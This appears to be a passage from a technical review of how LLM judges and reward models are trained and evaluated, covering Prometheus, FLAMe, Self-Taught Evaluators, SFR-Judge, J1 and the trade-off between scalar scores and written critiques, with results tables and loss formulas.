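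Prometheus had similar trouble with code. One answer contained a C++ program that was supposed to count how often a chosen word appeared in a file. The program overwrote the chosen word with each word it read, so it counted every word. GPT-4 found the bug but still gave the program a 3. Prometheus praised the program as correct and gave it a 5.

### What the rubric and the reference answer contribute

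Kim and colleagues measured what each part adds by training versions of Prometheus 7B that each left one part out. The first two columns give the correlation between each version's grades and the intended scores on Feedback Bench, first for rubrics that appeared in training and then for new ones. The last column gives the correlation with GPT-4's ordinary grades on Vicuna Bench.

| Version | Seen rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
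|---|---|---|---|
| Full Prometheus 7B | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer reduced performance the most in every column. One possible reason is that GPT-4 saw the 5-point reference when it wrote each answer in the data, so how much an answer differs from the reference is a clue to its intended score.

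Removing the rubric barely affected the judge's performance on rubrics it had seen in training. GPT-4 had written each instruction to test a particular rubric, so the judge could probably infer the criterion from the question. Performance fell more on new rubrics and on Vicuna Bench, which is closer to how a user would work because people wrote its rubrics for existing questions.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether training needs so many rubrics. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 Chat 13B on FLASK data, which has 12 broad rubrics. This judge scored 0.454 on Feedback Bench's new rubrics, against 0.860 for Prometheus 13B, but did better than Prometheus on FLASK itself, 0.517 against 0.467. The two training sets also differ in their questions and answers, so the gaps in scores can't be attributed to rubric variety alone. The results do suggest that a developer with one fixed set of criteria may do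 better to train a judge on those criteria.

### Prometheus 2 and the Preference Collection

The first Prometheus scored answers one at a time, so comparing two answers meant scoring each one. The scores often tied, and Kim and colleagues had to sample again until they differed. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced a judge that could also compare two answers directly, still by a criterion that the user supplies.

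The training data, called the Preference Collection, came from the Feedback Collection. Each instruction had five answers, which make ten possible pairs, so 20,000 instructions gave 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score was labeled the better one. GPT-4 then wrote new feedback for each pair on what the two answers had in common and how they differed.

The verdicts are therefore simulated too. Five annotators checked 200 examples and found that the feedback matched the verdict in 99.5% of them, but they did not check whether the verdict was right. Many of the pairs are also easy. In each set of ten, only four pairs have scores one point apart, and the other six differ by two points or more.

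When Prometheus compares two answers, the user gives it a criterion without descriptions of each score. *A package for evaluating the performance of language models with Prometheus*, the documentation for Prometheus-Eval's software library, gives an example about the fall of the Roman Empire. Two answers make nearly the same economic argument, but only the second cites historians. The criterion is whether the answer has good evidence, including citations, and the judge picks the second. It could not check whether the cited works support the argument, although the reference answer cites the same works.

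### Merging two sets of weights

The obvious way to teach a model both tasks is to train it on both datasets together. Kim and colleagues instead trained one copy of the base model on scoring and another on comparison, then combined the two copies into one model. In the simplest version, called linear merging, each weight in the final model is an average:

θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d is the weights of the scoring model (d for "direct assessment"), θ_p is the weights of the comparison model, and α is the share given to the scoring model. If a weight is 0.30 in the scoring model and 0.10 in the comparison model, it becomes 0.20 in the merged model when α is 0.5. The merged model is the same size as each of the original models and takes no more compute to run.

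The table compares the methods on two base models, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The scoring columns give the average correlation with GPT-4 on three tests, and the comparison columns give the average agreement with people on three other tests.

| Training | 7B scoring | 7B comparison, % | 8x7B scoring | 8x7B comparison, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring data only | 0.539 | 64.8 | 0.625 | 64.4 |
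| Comparison data only | – | 72.6 | – | 75.4 |
| Both datasets together | 0.485 | 73.1 | 0.595 | 75.3 |
| Separate training, then merging | 0.624 | 73.5 | 0.670 | 79.2 |

Joint training made both models worse at scoring than training on scoring alone, while merging made them better. Merging also improved pairwise comparison, clearly for the larger model but by less than a point for the smaller one. The merged 7B model's scoring average of 0.624 is probably a little high, because it includes a FLASK correlation of 0.659, the same as the larger model's, while the main results list 0.617 for the 7B model. With the lower figure, the average would be 0.610, still well above that of joint training.

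The benefit of merging seems to come from combining the two tasks, scoring and comparison, rather than from cancelling random errors by averaging any two models. Kim and colleagues merged two scoring models that differed only in their random seed, then did the same with two comparison models, and both merged models did slightly worse than a single one. They can't fully explain why combining the tasks helps, but their best guess is that the tasks are similar enough for the weights to combine without damage and different enough for each to add something.

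The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear. Before merging, it drops a random portion of the changes that training made to the base model's weights and enlarges the rest to compensate. Kim and colleagues chose it from six methods using the same benchmarks on which they report their results, so its reported results may be slightly too high. But plain linear merging did almost as well on the 7B model, averaging 0.652 against DARE-Linear's 0.660 on four scoring tests and 78.1% against 78.4% on four comparison tests.

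Another of the six, task arithmetic, has a puzzling result. The paper gives its formula as:

θ_final = θ_init + α × (θ_d − θ_init) + (1 − α) × (θ_p − θ_init)

The θ_init terms, the base model's weights, cancel out and leave the formula for linear merging. But task arithmetic scored 0.582 while linear merging scored 0.652, so the runs must have used settings that aren't in the formula.

### How good was Prometheus 2?

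The next table gives the correlation with human scores on FLASK, then the agreement with human choices on three sets of pairs. HHH Alignment has 221 pairs that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Judge | FLASK | HHH Alignment, % | MT-Bench, % | Auto-J's test, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B | 0.473 | 75.6 | 69.1 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.377 | 67.4 | 63.8 | 60.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
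| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 0.420 | 77.4 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 85.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 0.573 | 94.6 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.679 | 91.0 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

These figures exclude pairs that people called a tie, and each comparison comes from a single run. This is why Auto-J scores much higher here than the 54.8% in its developers' stricter test.

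On FLASK, Prometheus 2 8x7B closed nearly half of the gap between the first Prometheus and GPT-4. It gained much less on MT-Bench, where it beat its base model by only half a point.

A newer base model accounts for part of the improvement over the 2023 Prometheus. The old Prometheus 7B, built on LLaMA 2, averaged about 0.40 on the three scoring tests. Mistral 7B, trained on the same Feedback Collection, reached 0.54 without any merging.

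Prometheus 2 still depended heavily on reference answers. Without them, the 8x7B model's correlation with human scores on FLASK fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell from 0.679 to 0.616. The headline results therefore probably overstate how well Prometheus 2 grades without references. It also learned only two output formats, scores from 1 to 5 and a choice of A or B, and its developers warn that it may not handle others.

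### What later developers changed

Later projects extended the recipe to images and more languages. *Prometheus-Vision* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied it to answers about images. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, wrote 15,000 rubrics and 150,000 answers, again writing each answer to earn a set score. *M-Prometheus* (2025) introduced multilingual judges that work with or without a reference answer.

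Members of the Prometheus team also made the rubrics more specific. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 765 test items its own rubric. Under one rubric, the score depends on whether the answer predicts that Emma will remind Max of his past experience to persuade him not to break a castle. People wrote half of the original items, GPT-4 wrote the rest from those examples, and the researchers reviewed them all. According to *SPRI* (2025), these rubrics made judges more accurate than general or domain-wide criteria did.

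Argilla, which makes tools for building datasets, added Prometheus 2 to its distilabel library with ready-made rubrics for helpfulness, honesty and other broad qualities. Users can replace these rubrics, but the defaults are the kind of general standards that Prometheus was meant to move beyond.

Writing a good rubric is also harder than it looks. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes using the Prometheus software with a rubric for subject-verb agreement. An output gets a 1 if 81–100% of its sentences contain errors and a 2 if 50–79% do. An output with errors in four out of five sentences (80%) fits neither description, so the rubric doesn't determine which score the judge should give.

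The Feedback Collection remains in use. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) trains a judge on 34,261 examples, 22,450 of them from the Feedback Collection. The judge converts the answer and each score description into lists of numbers and picks the description that matches the answer most closely. It writes no feedback. Paramasivam and Rajkumar also addressed the problem of simulated scores in the 8,039 examples they generated themselves, by keeping an example only if a second grader gave it exactly the intended score without seeing that score. They do not report applying this check to the examples from the Feedback Collection.

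Like the first Prometheus, RubriX had a large lead on simulated scores that did not carry over to human ones. On new rubrics, mostly from the Feedback Collection, it matched the simulated score exactly 75.4% of the time, against 57.1% for Jev, a commercial judge. Jev was more accurate on six of eight human-labelled datasets.

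## How did training move beyond copying GPT-4's verdicts?

PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus learned their verdicts and reasoning from text written by a GPT model. From 2024, developers began to replace the GPT verdicts with ones from people, from pairs built so that one answer is worse, or from programs that check maths answers. At first another language model usually still wrote the reasoning, but reinforcement learning later let the judge develop its own.

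### Pooling human judgments

For years, researchers had paid people to grade machine-written text, and much of the data was public. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a judge called FLAMe on 5.3 million of these judgments. They left out labels written by models such as GPT-4 because the labels might be wrong and using them carried legal risk.

The datasets followed no common format and often lacked documentation. Vu and colleagues spent three to four hours on each one and asked its creators about anything unclear. They divided the data into 102 tasks and wrote instructions for each. In one task, the judge reads a news article and a summary, then decides whether the article supports everything in the summary. In one example, the article is about a council selling a Henry Moore sculpture of a woman. The summary describes her as "sitting on a concrete plinth",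 a detail that isn't in the article, so the right answer is no. In other tasks, the judge picks the better of two answers, gives a score for coherence, or picks the correct program from a pair in which one has a bug.

FLAMe started from Google's PaLM 2 24B and was trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each, or 960,000 examples in total, so it used fewer than one in five of the judgments collected.

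Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 62.9% to 86.0%, level with GPT-4's 85.9%. The base model had scored 45.2% on the reasoning pairs, worse than guessing, so some of the gain probably came from learning to do the task at all. Another 50 training steps on four sets of pairwise choices raised the overall score to 87.8%. Those steps used only 400 examples, eight per step, which suggests that FLAMe already had most of the ability it needed and was adjusting to the kind of question in the test.

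Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe beat all the proprietary models they tested on 8 of 12 benchmarks, but this counts the best of three FLAMe versions on each. The general version beat them on six, including HelpSteer, although its training data included a different part of HelpSteer. For another version, Vu and colleagues chose the mix of training tasks by its effect on RewardBench. This version reached 87.0% there with about 25 times less training data, but did worse elsewhere, scoring 35.9 on HelpSteer against the general version's 48.4.

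FLAMe showed what public human labels could do, but Google does not appear to have released the weights that outside users would need to run it. The Decoder described the system as open source in *Google DeepMind develops open source AI to tackle biases*, but Vu and colleagues promised only the data, and PaLM 2 is a closed model. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the other open judges in their comparison themselves but copied FLAMe's published scores.

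### Pairs whose better answer is known in advance

Human labels are expensive, and they go out of date as models improve. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, avoided them by making pairs in which one answer should be worse. The Meta team's procedure has five steps:

1. Take real user requests from WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, and keep the 20,582 that a model classifies as reasoning.
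2. Have Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, answer each request normally. This is the better answer.
3. Have Mixtral write a similar request with a different meaning, and answer that one well. This is the worse answer, because it responds to the wrong request.
4. Show a judge both answers in random order and sample 15 gradings. Keep one that picks the better answer, or drop the pair if none does.
5. Fine-tune Llama 3 70B on the gradings kept, then use the new judge to repeat step 4. Each round of training starts again from the original Llama.

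For example, if a user asks how to calculate compound interest, the altered request might ask about simple interest. A clear and correct explanation of simple interest is then the worse answer to the original question. Asking Mixtral directly for a bad answer worked less well, giving 80.7% on RewardBench after one round, compared with 83.8% using altered requests.

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also ran the procedure on HelpSteer2, a set of human-labelled answers. The table gives RewardBench accuracy after each round. RewardBench's Chat Hard category consists mostly of pairs that test whether an answer follows the instruction.

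| Round | Synthetic: overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Human labels: overall | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 87.0 | 74.2 | 87.8 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 85.1 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 | – | – | – |

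After four rounds of training each, the gap between synthetic pairs and human labels is 0.7 points. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger gap, but it sets 88.3% after five rounds on synthetic pairs against 85.6% after one round on human labels. The smaller gap is still a good result for a method that needs no human preferences.

"Self-taught" is also a slight exaggeration. Llama learned from its own gradings only after the first round. Mixtral wrote the gradings for that round, which produced 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained.

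The judge improved less on reasoning than on the other two harder categories, even though all the requests came from the reasoning category. This is probably because the worse answer in each pair fails by answering a different question, not because its logic is faulty. The judge therefore practices noticing answers that miss the point, which is much the same skill that Chat Hard tests. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, which was not designed around this kind of failure, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

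Step 4 is a form of rejection sampling, which the CompassJudger project used on a wider range of data. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) introduced a single judge for scoring, comparing and critiquing, and reported the best results of any open model on JudgerBench, a test from the same developers. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) combined public and synthetic judging data, used rejection sampling to select written reasoning, and added a training signal based on whether the verdict was correct. The paper notes that sampling many gradings takes a lot of compute and that a model that writes training text can make things up. Checking the verdict does not catch false statements in a grading that happens to pick the right answer.

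### Learning from wrong verdicts

Rejection sampling discards every grading that reaches the wrong verdict. In September 2024, Wang, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce posted a method that also uses the wrong gradings, through DPO.

They started with public datasets in which people or models had already labelled the answers. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 20 gradings for each item, and the existing label sorted these into right and wrong. The core of the DPO loss for one pair of gradings is:

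L = −log σ(β × (Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Here Δ⁺ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the right grading, and Δ⁻ is the same for the wrong one. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the judge stays to the original model. Before training, both changes are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the right grading rises by 5 while that of the wrong one falls by 5, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31.

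This formula depends only on the gap between the right and wrong gradings, so the loss also falls when both become less likely, as long as the wrong one falls further. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the right grading. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes a similar judge, Con-J, whose training uses up to four right-and-wrong pairs drawn from eight sampled gradings and also includes an SFT term.

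Salesforce trained its SFR-Judge models on 680,000 pairs. In 70% of them, the judge compares full gradings, including their critiques. Another 15% contain only the verdicts, because only a few words in a long critique decide the outcome, and the training signal can get lost among the rest. In the last 15%, the judge reads a grading and has to reconstruct the answer it was about.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested these parts on the 8B model. The table gives average accuracy on seven pairwise tests, average correlation on four scoring tests, and average accuracy on two yes-or-no tests.

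| 8B judge | Pairwise, % | Scoring | Yes or no, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 71.3 | 0.55 | 82.4 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 0.66 | 82.8 |
| SFT and DPO, no bare verdicts | 76.3 | 0.68 | 84.3 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction | 80.3 | 0.70 | 84.8 |
| SFT and DPO, all three kinds | 80.9 | 0.68 | 85.4 |

How much the judge gained from training on wrong gradings depended on the task. In pairwise comparison, SFT added only 1.9 points and the full DPO recipe another 7.7. In scoring, SFT produced most of the gain. Training on bare verdicts helped comparison a great deal, even though the judge wrote critiques during the test. Training on reconstructing answers made little difference. The pairwise averages are slightly too high because Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each test in both orders and reported the better run, though this applies to every row.

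Wrong gradings are most useful when they are plausible. In an earlier experiment, Wang, Xu and colleagues took the right gradings from the 70B model and the wrong ones from either the same model or the weaker 8B version. Using the weaker model for the wrong gradings lowered pairwise accuracy from 78.8% to 77.6% and consistency from 85.9% to 80.7%. This may be because a judge can tell the stronger model's gradings from the weaker model's by style, without learning what makes a verdict wrong.

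### Rewarding the right verdict

With DPO, the judge in this recipe still learned from gradings that another model had written in advance. In 2025, several groups switched to reinforcement learning, so that the judge learned from gradings it wrote itself. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what reinforcement learning adds, because it used the same training pairs as EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge trained with DPO.

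The method needs verdicts that a program can check, even for open-ended requests. J1 uses pairs of answers where the better one is known in advance, so the program only has to check which answer the judge chose. Of its 22,000 pairs, 17,000 use WildChat requests, with the worse answer written for an altered version of the request, as in Self-Taught Evaluators. The other 5,000 use maths problems, where the worse answer reaches the wrong result.

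The basic reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. Suppose the judge writes eight gradings of a pair of answers and six are right. The average reward is 0.75, so GRPO treats each right grading as 0.25 better than average and each wrong one as 0.75 worse, making the right gradings more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, that pair doesn't change the judge. Over training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the two answers before deciding, usually in about 500 tokens.

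Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts did not help overall, and neither did a reward for correct formatting.

The next table compares J1 with three other models of each size. One part of the PPE benchmark uses people's choices on Chatbot Arena, and the other uses answers that a program can mark right or wrong. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

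| Judge | Training | PPE, human choices | PPE, correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None for judging | 56.4 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 32.3 |
| R1-distilled 8B | SFT on general reasoning | 59.4 | 58.4 | 73.7 | 30.5 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | DPO | 55.5 | 53.0 | 83.0 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | GRPO | 60.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None for judging | 65.9 | 65.7 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
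| R1-distilled 70B | SFT on general reasoning | 66.1 | 71.1 | 86.9 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | DPO | 65.6 | 70.2 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B | GRPO | 66.3 | 72.9 | 93.3 | 60.0 |

With the same training data, GRPO beat DPO on all four tests at 8B and on three of the four at 70B. The advantage was much larger for the small model. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, J1 8B, trained with GRPO, got 41 more right than EvalPlanner 8B, trained with DPO. J1 70B got 12 more right than EvalPlanner 70B, a difference that could be due to chance.

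At 70B, agreement with human choices barely rose, from 65.9% for the prompted model to 66.3% for J1. J1's training labels reward noticing that an answer is wrong or off topic, but they carry little information about which of two decent answers a person would prefer.

These results do not settle how reinforcement learning compares with SFT. The R1-distilled models learned by SFT from 800,000 pieces of reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but that text was not about grading. A fair test would apply SFT to J1's own 22,000 pairs, which the comparison does not do. *JudgeLRM* (2025), which also trains a judge by reinforcement learning, offers indirect evidence. It sorted PandaLM's questions into five categories and found that SFT helped less in categories where more of the questions needed reasoning to grade. However, five categories are few, and they may differ in other ways.

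### Reducing position bias through the reward

J1 also tests a reward aimed at position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two responses swap places. Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same training batch, then tried a stricter reward that gives 1 only when the judge is right in both orders.

They also trained a pointwise version, which cannot have a position bias because it sees one answer at a time. Training it required no human scores, because the judge scored the two answers separately from 0 to 10 and earned the reward if the better answer got the higher score. The table shows how often each 8B judge was right in both orders, and how often it changed its verdict when the order was swapped or, for a pointwise judge, gave both answers the same score.

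| 8B judge | PPE correctness, right | Flips or ties | JudgeBench, right | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, prompted | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Pairwise, trained on one order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Pairwise, trained on both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Pairwise, stricter reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| Pointwise, prompted | 42.9 | 25.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 |
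| Pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 | 8.0 |

The stricter reward worked, but asking the untrained model to score each response separately did about as well as the best pairwise training. Training this pointwise version added about 11 points on each test. The choice between pointwise and pairwise mattered less at 70B, where the pointwise judge scored 65.0% on PPE correctness, compared with 61.2% for the pairwise judge, and both scored 60.0% on JudgeBench.

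### Judges that write their own standards

Two other reasoning judges from 2025 write out their grading standards before applying them. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B model, writes a set of principles for each question, then critiques and scores the answers against them. For example, it might put accuracy first for a question about tax law and warmth first for a birthday poem. Users don't need to supply a rubric, but they lose control over the standard. RM-R1 writes rubrics for open-ended chat, but for maths and code it first solves the problem itself.

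Both use reinforcement learning after an initial SFT stage and depend on human-annotated preference pairs, which J1 does not use. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM used 1.27 million examples for SFT and 237,000 for reinforcement learning.

A developer can also tailor the reward to a specific task. *JURIST* (2026) trains judges to choose between programs, and runs each program against test cases to find the right choice. No human labelling is needed, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the quality of the tests.

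### More stages or more data?

*FairJudge* (2026) combines these methods, using SFT first, then DPO, then GRPO. Its DPO stage treats a stronger teacher's grading as the preferred one and a grading from the judge being trained or a weaker model as the rejected one, whereas Salesforce used a label to decide which was which. If the teacher is wrong and the weaker judge is right, this stage teaches the mistake. In this respect, it resembles the imitation of 2023 more than its place in a three-stage recipe suggests. Salesforce's experiment with weaker negatives also gives some reason for caution about pairing gradings from models of different strength.

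*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) instead uses a simple method and much more data. Its judges, called FARE, come in 8B and 20B sizes and learn by SFT on gradings selected through rejection sampling. The training set has 2.5 million samples, over 100 times as many as J1's, and covers five tasks: comparing two answers, giving a single score, checking each step of a solution, verifying an answer with a reference, and verifying one without. FARE's developers argue that the field had concentrated on new methods such as reinforcement learning and neglected large datasets.

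FARE's developers report that their 8B model competes with larger specialised judges and that their 20B model set a new standard among judges that users can run themselves. They also used FARE to check answers while training other models. These results show that a judge can be competitive without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the same 2.5 million samples might still improve it, and J1's comparison with EvalPlanner suggests that it could, at least for small models.

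### How much comes from the base model?

Base models improved quickly over the same period, which makes the gains from judge training look larger than they were. Llama 3 70B, the starting point for Self-Taught Evaluators, scored 75.4% on RewardBench when prompted. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 82.2% with no judge training. That 6.8-point gain is more than half of what five rounds of training had added to Llama 3. Training still helped the newer model. Wang, Xu and colleagues list a Self-Taught Evaluator based on Llama 3.1 at 90.0%.

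Model size matters even more. On PPE as a whole, the prompted Llama models scored 55.5% at 8B and 65.8% at 70B, a difference of 10.3 points, though the 70B model was also a newer release. J1's training added 4.3 points to the 8B model and 3.8 to the 70B. J1 70B beat DeepSeek-GRM, 69.6% to 62.2%, which Whitehouse and colleagues attribute to the quality of their synthetic pairs. But the comparison is weak evidence about either team's data because the models differ so much in size. Llama 3.3 70B is more than twice as large as DeepSeek-GRM and outscored it even before J1's training, while J1 8B scored below DeepSeek-GRM at 59.8%.

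The baseline's prompt can also change the apparent gain from training. In the Salesforce study, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.2% on the seven pairwise tests with RewardBench's default prompt and 71.2% with a prompt that Wang, Xu and colleagues wrote. Their trained 8B judge averaged 80.9%, a gain of about 28 points over the first result or about 10 over the second. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 82.1% with the best prompt, and training raised this to only 84.3%. The 70B model had also been the teacher, so it was learning from a selection of its own gradings.

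Small models have therefore gained the most from judge training. With a good prompt, a large recent model already scores nearly as well as it would after training, at least on these tests. Scores have continued to rise since J1. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 88.3 on JudgeBench for a judge trained to supply rewards, against 60.0 for J1 70B, although the two reports may treat changes in the order of the answers differently. The newer judge's score fell to 83.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per grading, because some gradings hit the limit before reaching a verdict.

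## Should a judge write a critique or only give a score?

The judges described so far write out their verdicts, and the reasoning judges of 2025 write hundreds of tokens before giving one. A scalar reward model outputs only a number. Written reasoning seems to help most when a judge has to check the steps of an answer or grade material unlike its training data. For other grading tasks, a scalar model is often as accurate and takes far less compute to run.

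### How a scalar reward model learns

A scalar reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. This layer converts the model's final internal state into a single number, r, instead of predicting the next token.

People find it hard to supply such numbers, but they can say which of two answers is better. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links scores to choices:

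P(first answer preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model implies a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. Training minimises this loss over many human choices:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.37 if the person chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second. The correction to the scores is more than twice as large in the second case.

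The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%, so a score of 1.2 doesn't mean that an answer is good. Training compares answers to the same question, so scores for different questions aren't necessarily comparable either.

### Turning a written verdict into a number

To use a generative judge's verdict as a reward, a training procedure must first convert it to a number. The simplest way is to read the score the judge wrote, but a scale with few possible scores produces many ties. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to score from 0 to 10 in half points, which gives 21 possible scores. In early tests, finer steps such as tenths often produced scores with little basis in the judge's analysis.

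A finer number comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible score:

expected score = Σ s × P(s)

If the judge gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to scores of 6, 7 and 8 for one answer, the expected score is 0.6 + 4.2 + 2.4 = 7.2. If it gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another answer, the expected score is 6.8. The judge would most likely write a 7 for both answers, but their expected scores differ.

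The same idea works for other verdicts. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, had a model decide whether a solution was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. For pairs, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, ran the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

r₁ − r₂ = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.69 gives back the difference of 0.8.

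Critiques interfere with scores calculated from token probabilities. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RRC* that the probabilities often collapse onto a single score when the judge reasons first. After a paragraph arguing that an answer deserves a 7, the next token is almost certain to be "7", so the expected score is about 7. Sampling several critiques restores some detail. If 24 of 32 critiques favour the first answer, the estimated probability that it is better is 0.75 and the difference in reward is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10.

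Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead rank the answers that the policy writes for each question. An answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons, so they also offer a version that compares each answer with a few fixed ones. With two fixed answers, that takes 16 comparisons.

### What each design offers

A critique shows developers the reasons a judge gives for its choice, while a scalar model shows only which answer scored lower. In one example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean, and one answer names two while the other names three. A prompted Llama model chose the longer list because it was more detailed. Their trained judge wrote that the user had asked for two, and chose the shorter answer.

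Users can also change a generative judge's rubric in the prompt, as with Prometheus. An ordinary scalar model learns its standard from the training comparisons, so changing the standard means collecting new comparisons and retraining. CE-RM writes its own criteria from the question alone, so it grades every answer to that question on the same criteria. Hu and colleagues tested this by prompting Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model. Using the same criteria for every answer, instead of writing new ones for each, raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.0% on RM-Bench, which has six answers per question, but only from 90.3% to 90.6% on RewardBench, which has two.

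Using more computation can make a generative judge more accurate, while a scalar model gives the same number each time. Averaging four of CE-RM's gradings raised its average over five benchmarks from 77.4% to 80.2%. But Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, found that averaging up to 16 critiques helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.7 points. Even there, the gain was consistent only for answers of one or two sentences.

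The main advantage of a scalar model is speed. Based on the timings Zhu and colleagues report, the 7B JudgeLM takes about 0.3 GPU-seconds per pair when it gives only scores and 4.8 when it also gives reasons. The measurements date from 2023, so the ratio is more informative than the absolute times.

Scalar models also rarely give ties, because their scores are continuous, and their output is never malformed. Unreadable verdicts can be a serious problem for generative judges. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Rubric-RM, a generative judge, on science answers. Its best accuracy was 67.0% on readable verdicts, but 48.7% when unreadable ones counted as errors.

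### Comparisons on the same data

Comparing published judges can't show whether critiques help, because the judges usually differ in size and training data. Zhu and colleagues trained two 7B judges on the same 3,500 examples and changed only the order of the output.

| Output order | Agreement with GPT-4, % | Consistency, % | Shifts to first position, % | Shifts to second position, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
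| Scores first | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 |
| Explanation first | 75.54 | 74.39 | 15.05 | 10.56 |

Explaining first made no real difference to accuracy, as agreement differed by about 17 pairs out of 5,000. It reduced the preference for the first position, but mostly by increasing shifts to the second. Swapping the answers still changed about a quarter of verdicts.

Ankner and colleagues found a clearer benefit. Their judge writes a critique of an answer, then a scalar layer uses the critique in scoring the answer. On RewardBench, it was more accurate than ordinary scalar judges built from the same Llama 3 models and trained on the same preference pairs, by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. When each judge picked the best of 16 answers, the critiquing judge's picks had an ArenaHard win rate only 1.84 points higher at 8B and 0.89 at 70B. Unlike the ordinary judges, the critiquing judge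 was also trained on critiques from the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, so some of the gain may come from this extra training data.

Mahan and colleagues avoided this problem by training their judge on its own reasoning, using DPO to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict. Every model in the table started from Llama 3.1 8B. UltraFeedback contains general requests, and UltraInteract covers maths, code and logic. The middle column gives the best result among judges that write no reasoning, including scalar models.

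| Training data and test | Prompted, % | Trained, no reasoning, % | Trained, with reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, tested on the same kind of data | 67.8 | about 74 | 73.9 |
| UltraFeedback, tested on RewardBench | 77.8 | 78.9 | 81.9 |
| UltraInteract, tested on the same kind of data | 68.8 | about 94 | 90.2 |
| UltraInteract, tested on RewardBench reasoning | 76.6 | 70.8 | 87.2 |

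Reasoning didn't help on familiar data and sometimes hurt, but it gave a 16-point lead on unfamiliar reasoning questions. The Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance on those questions, which suggests it had learned a superficial clue that favored the worse answers in the new test.

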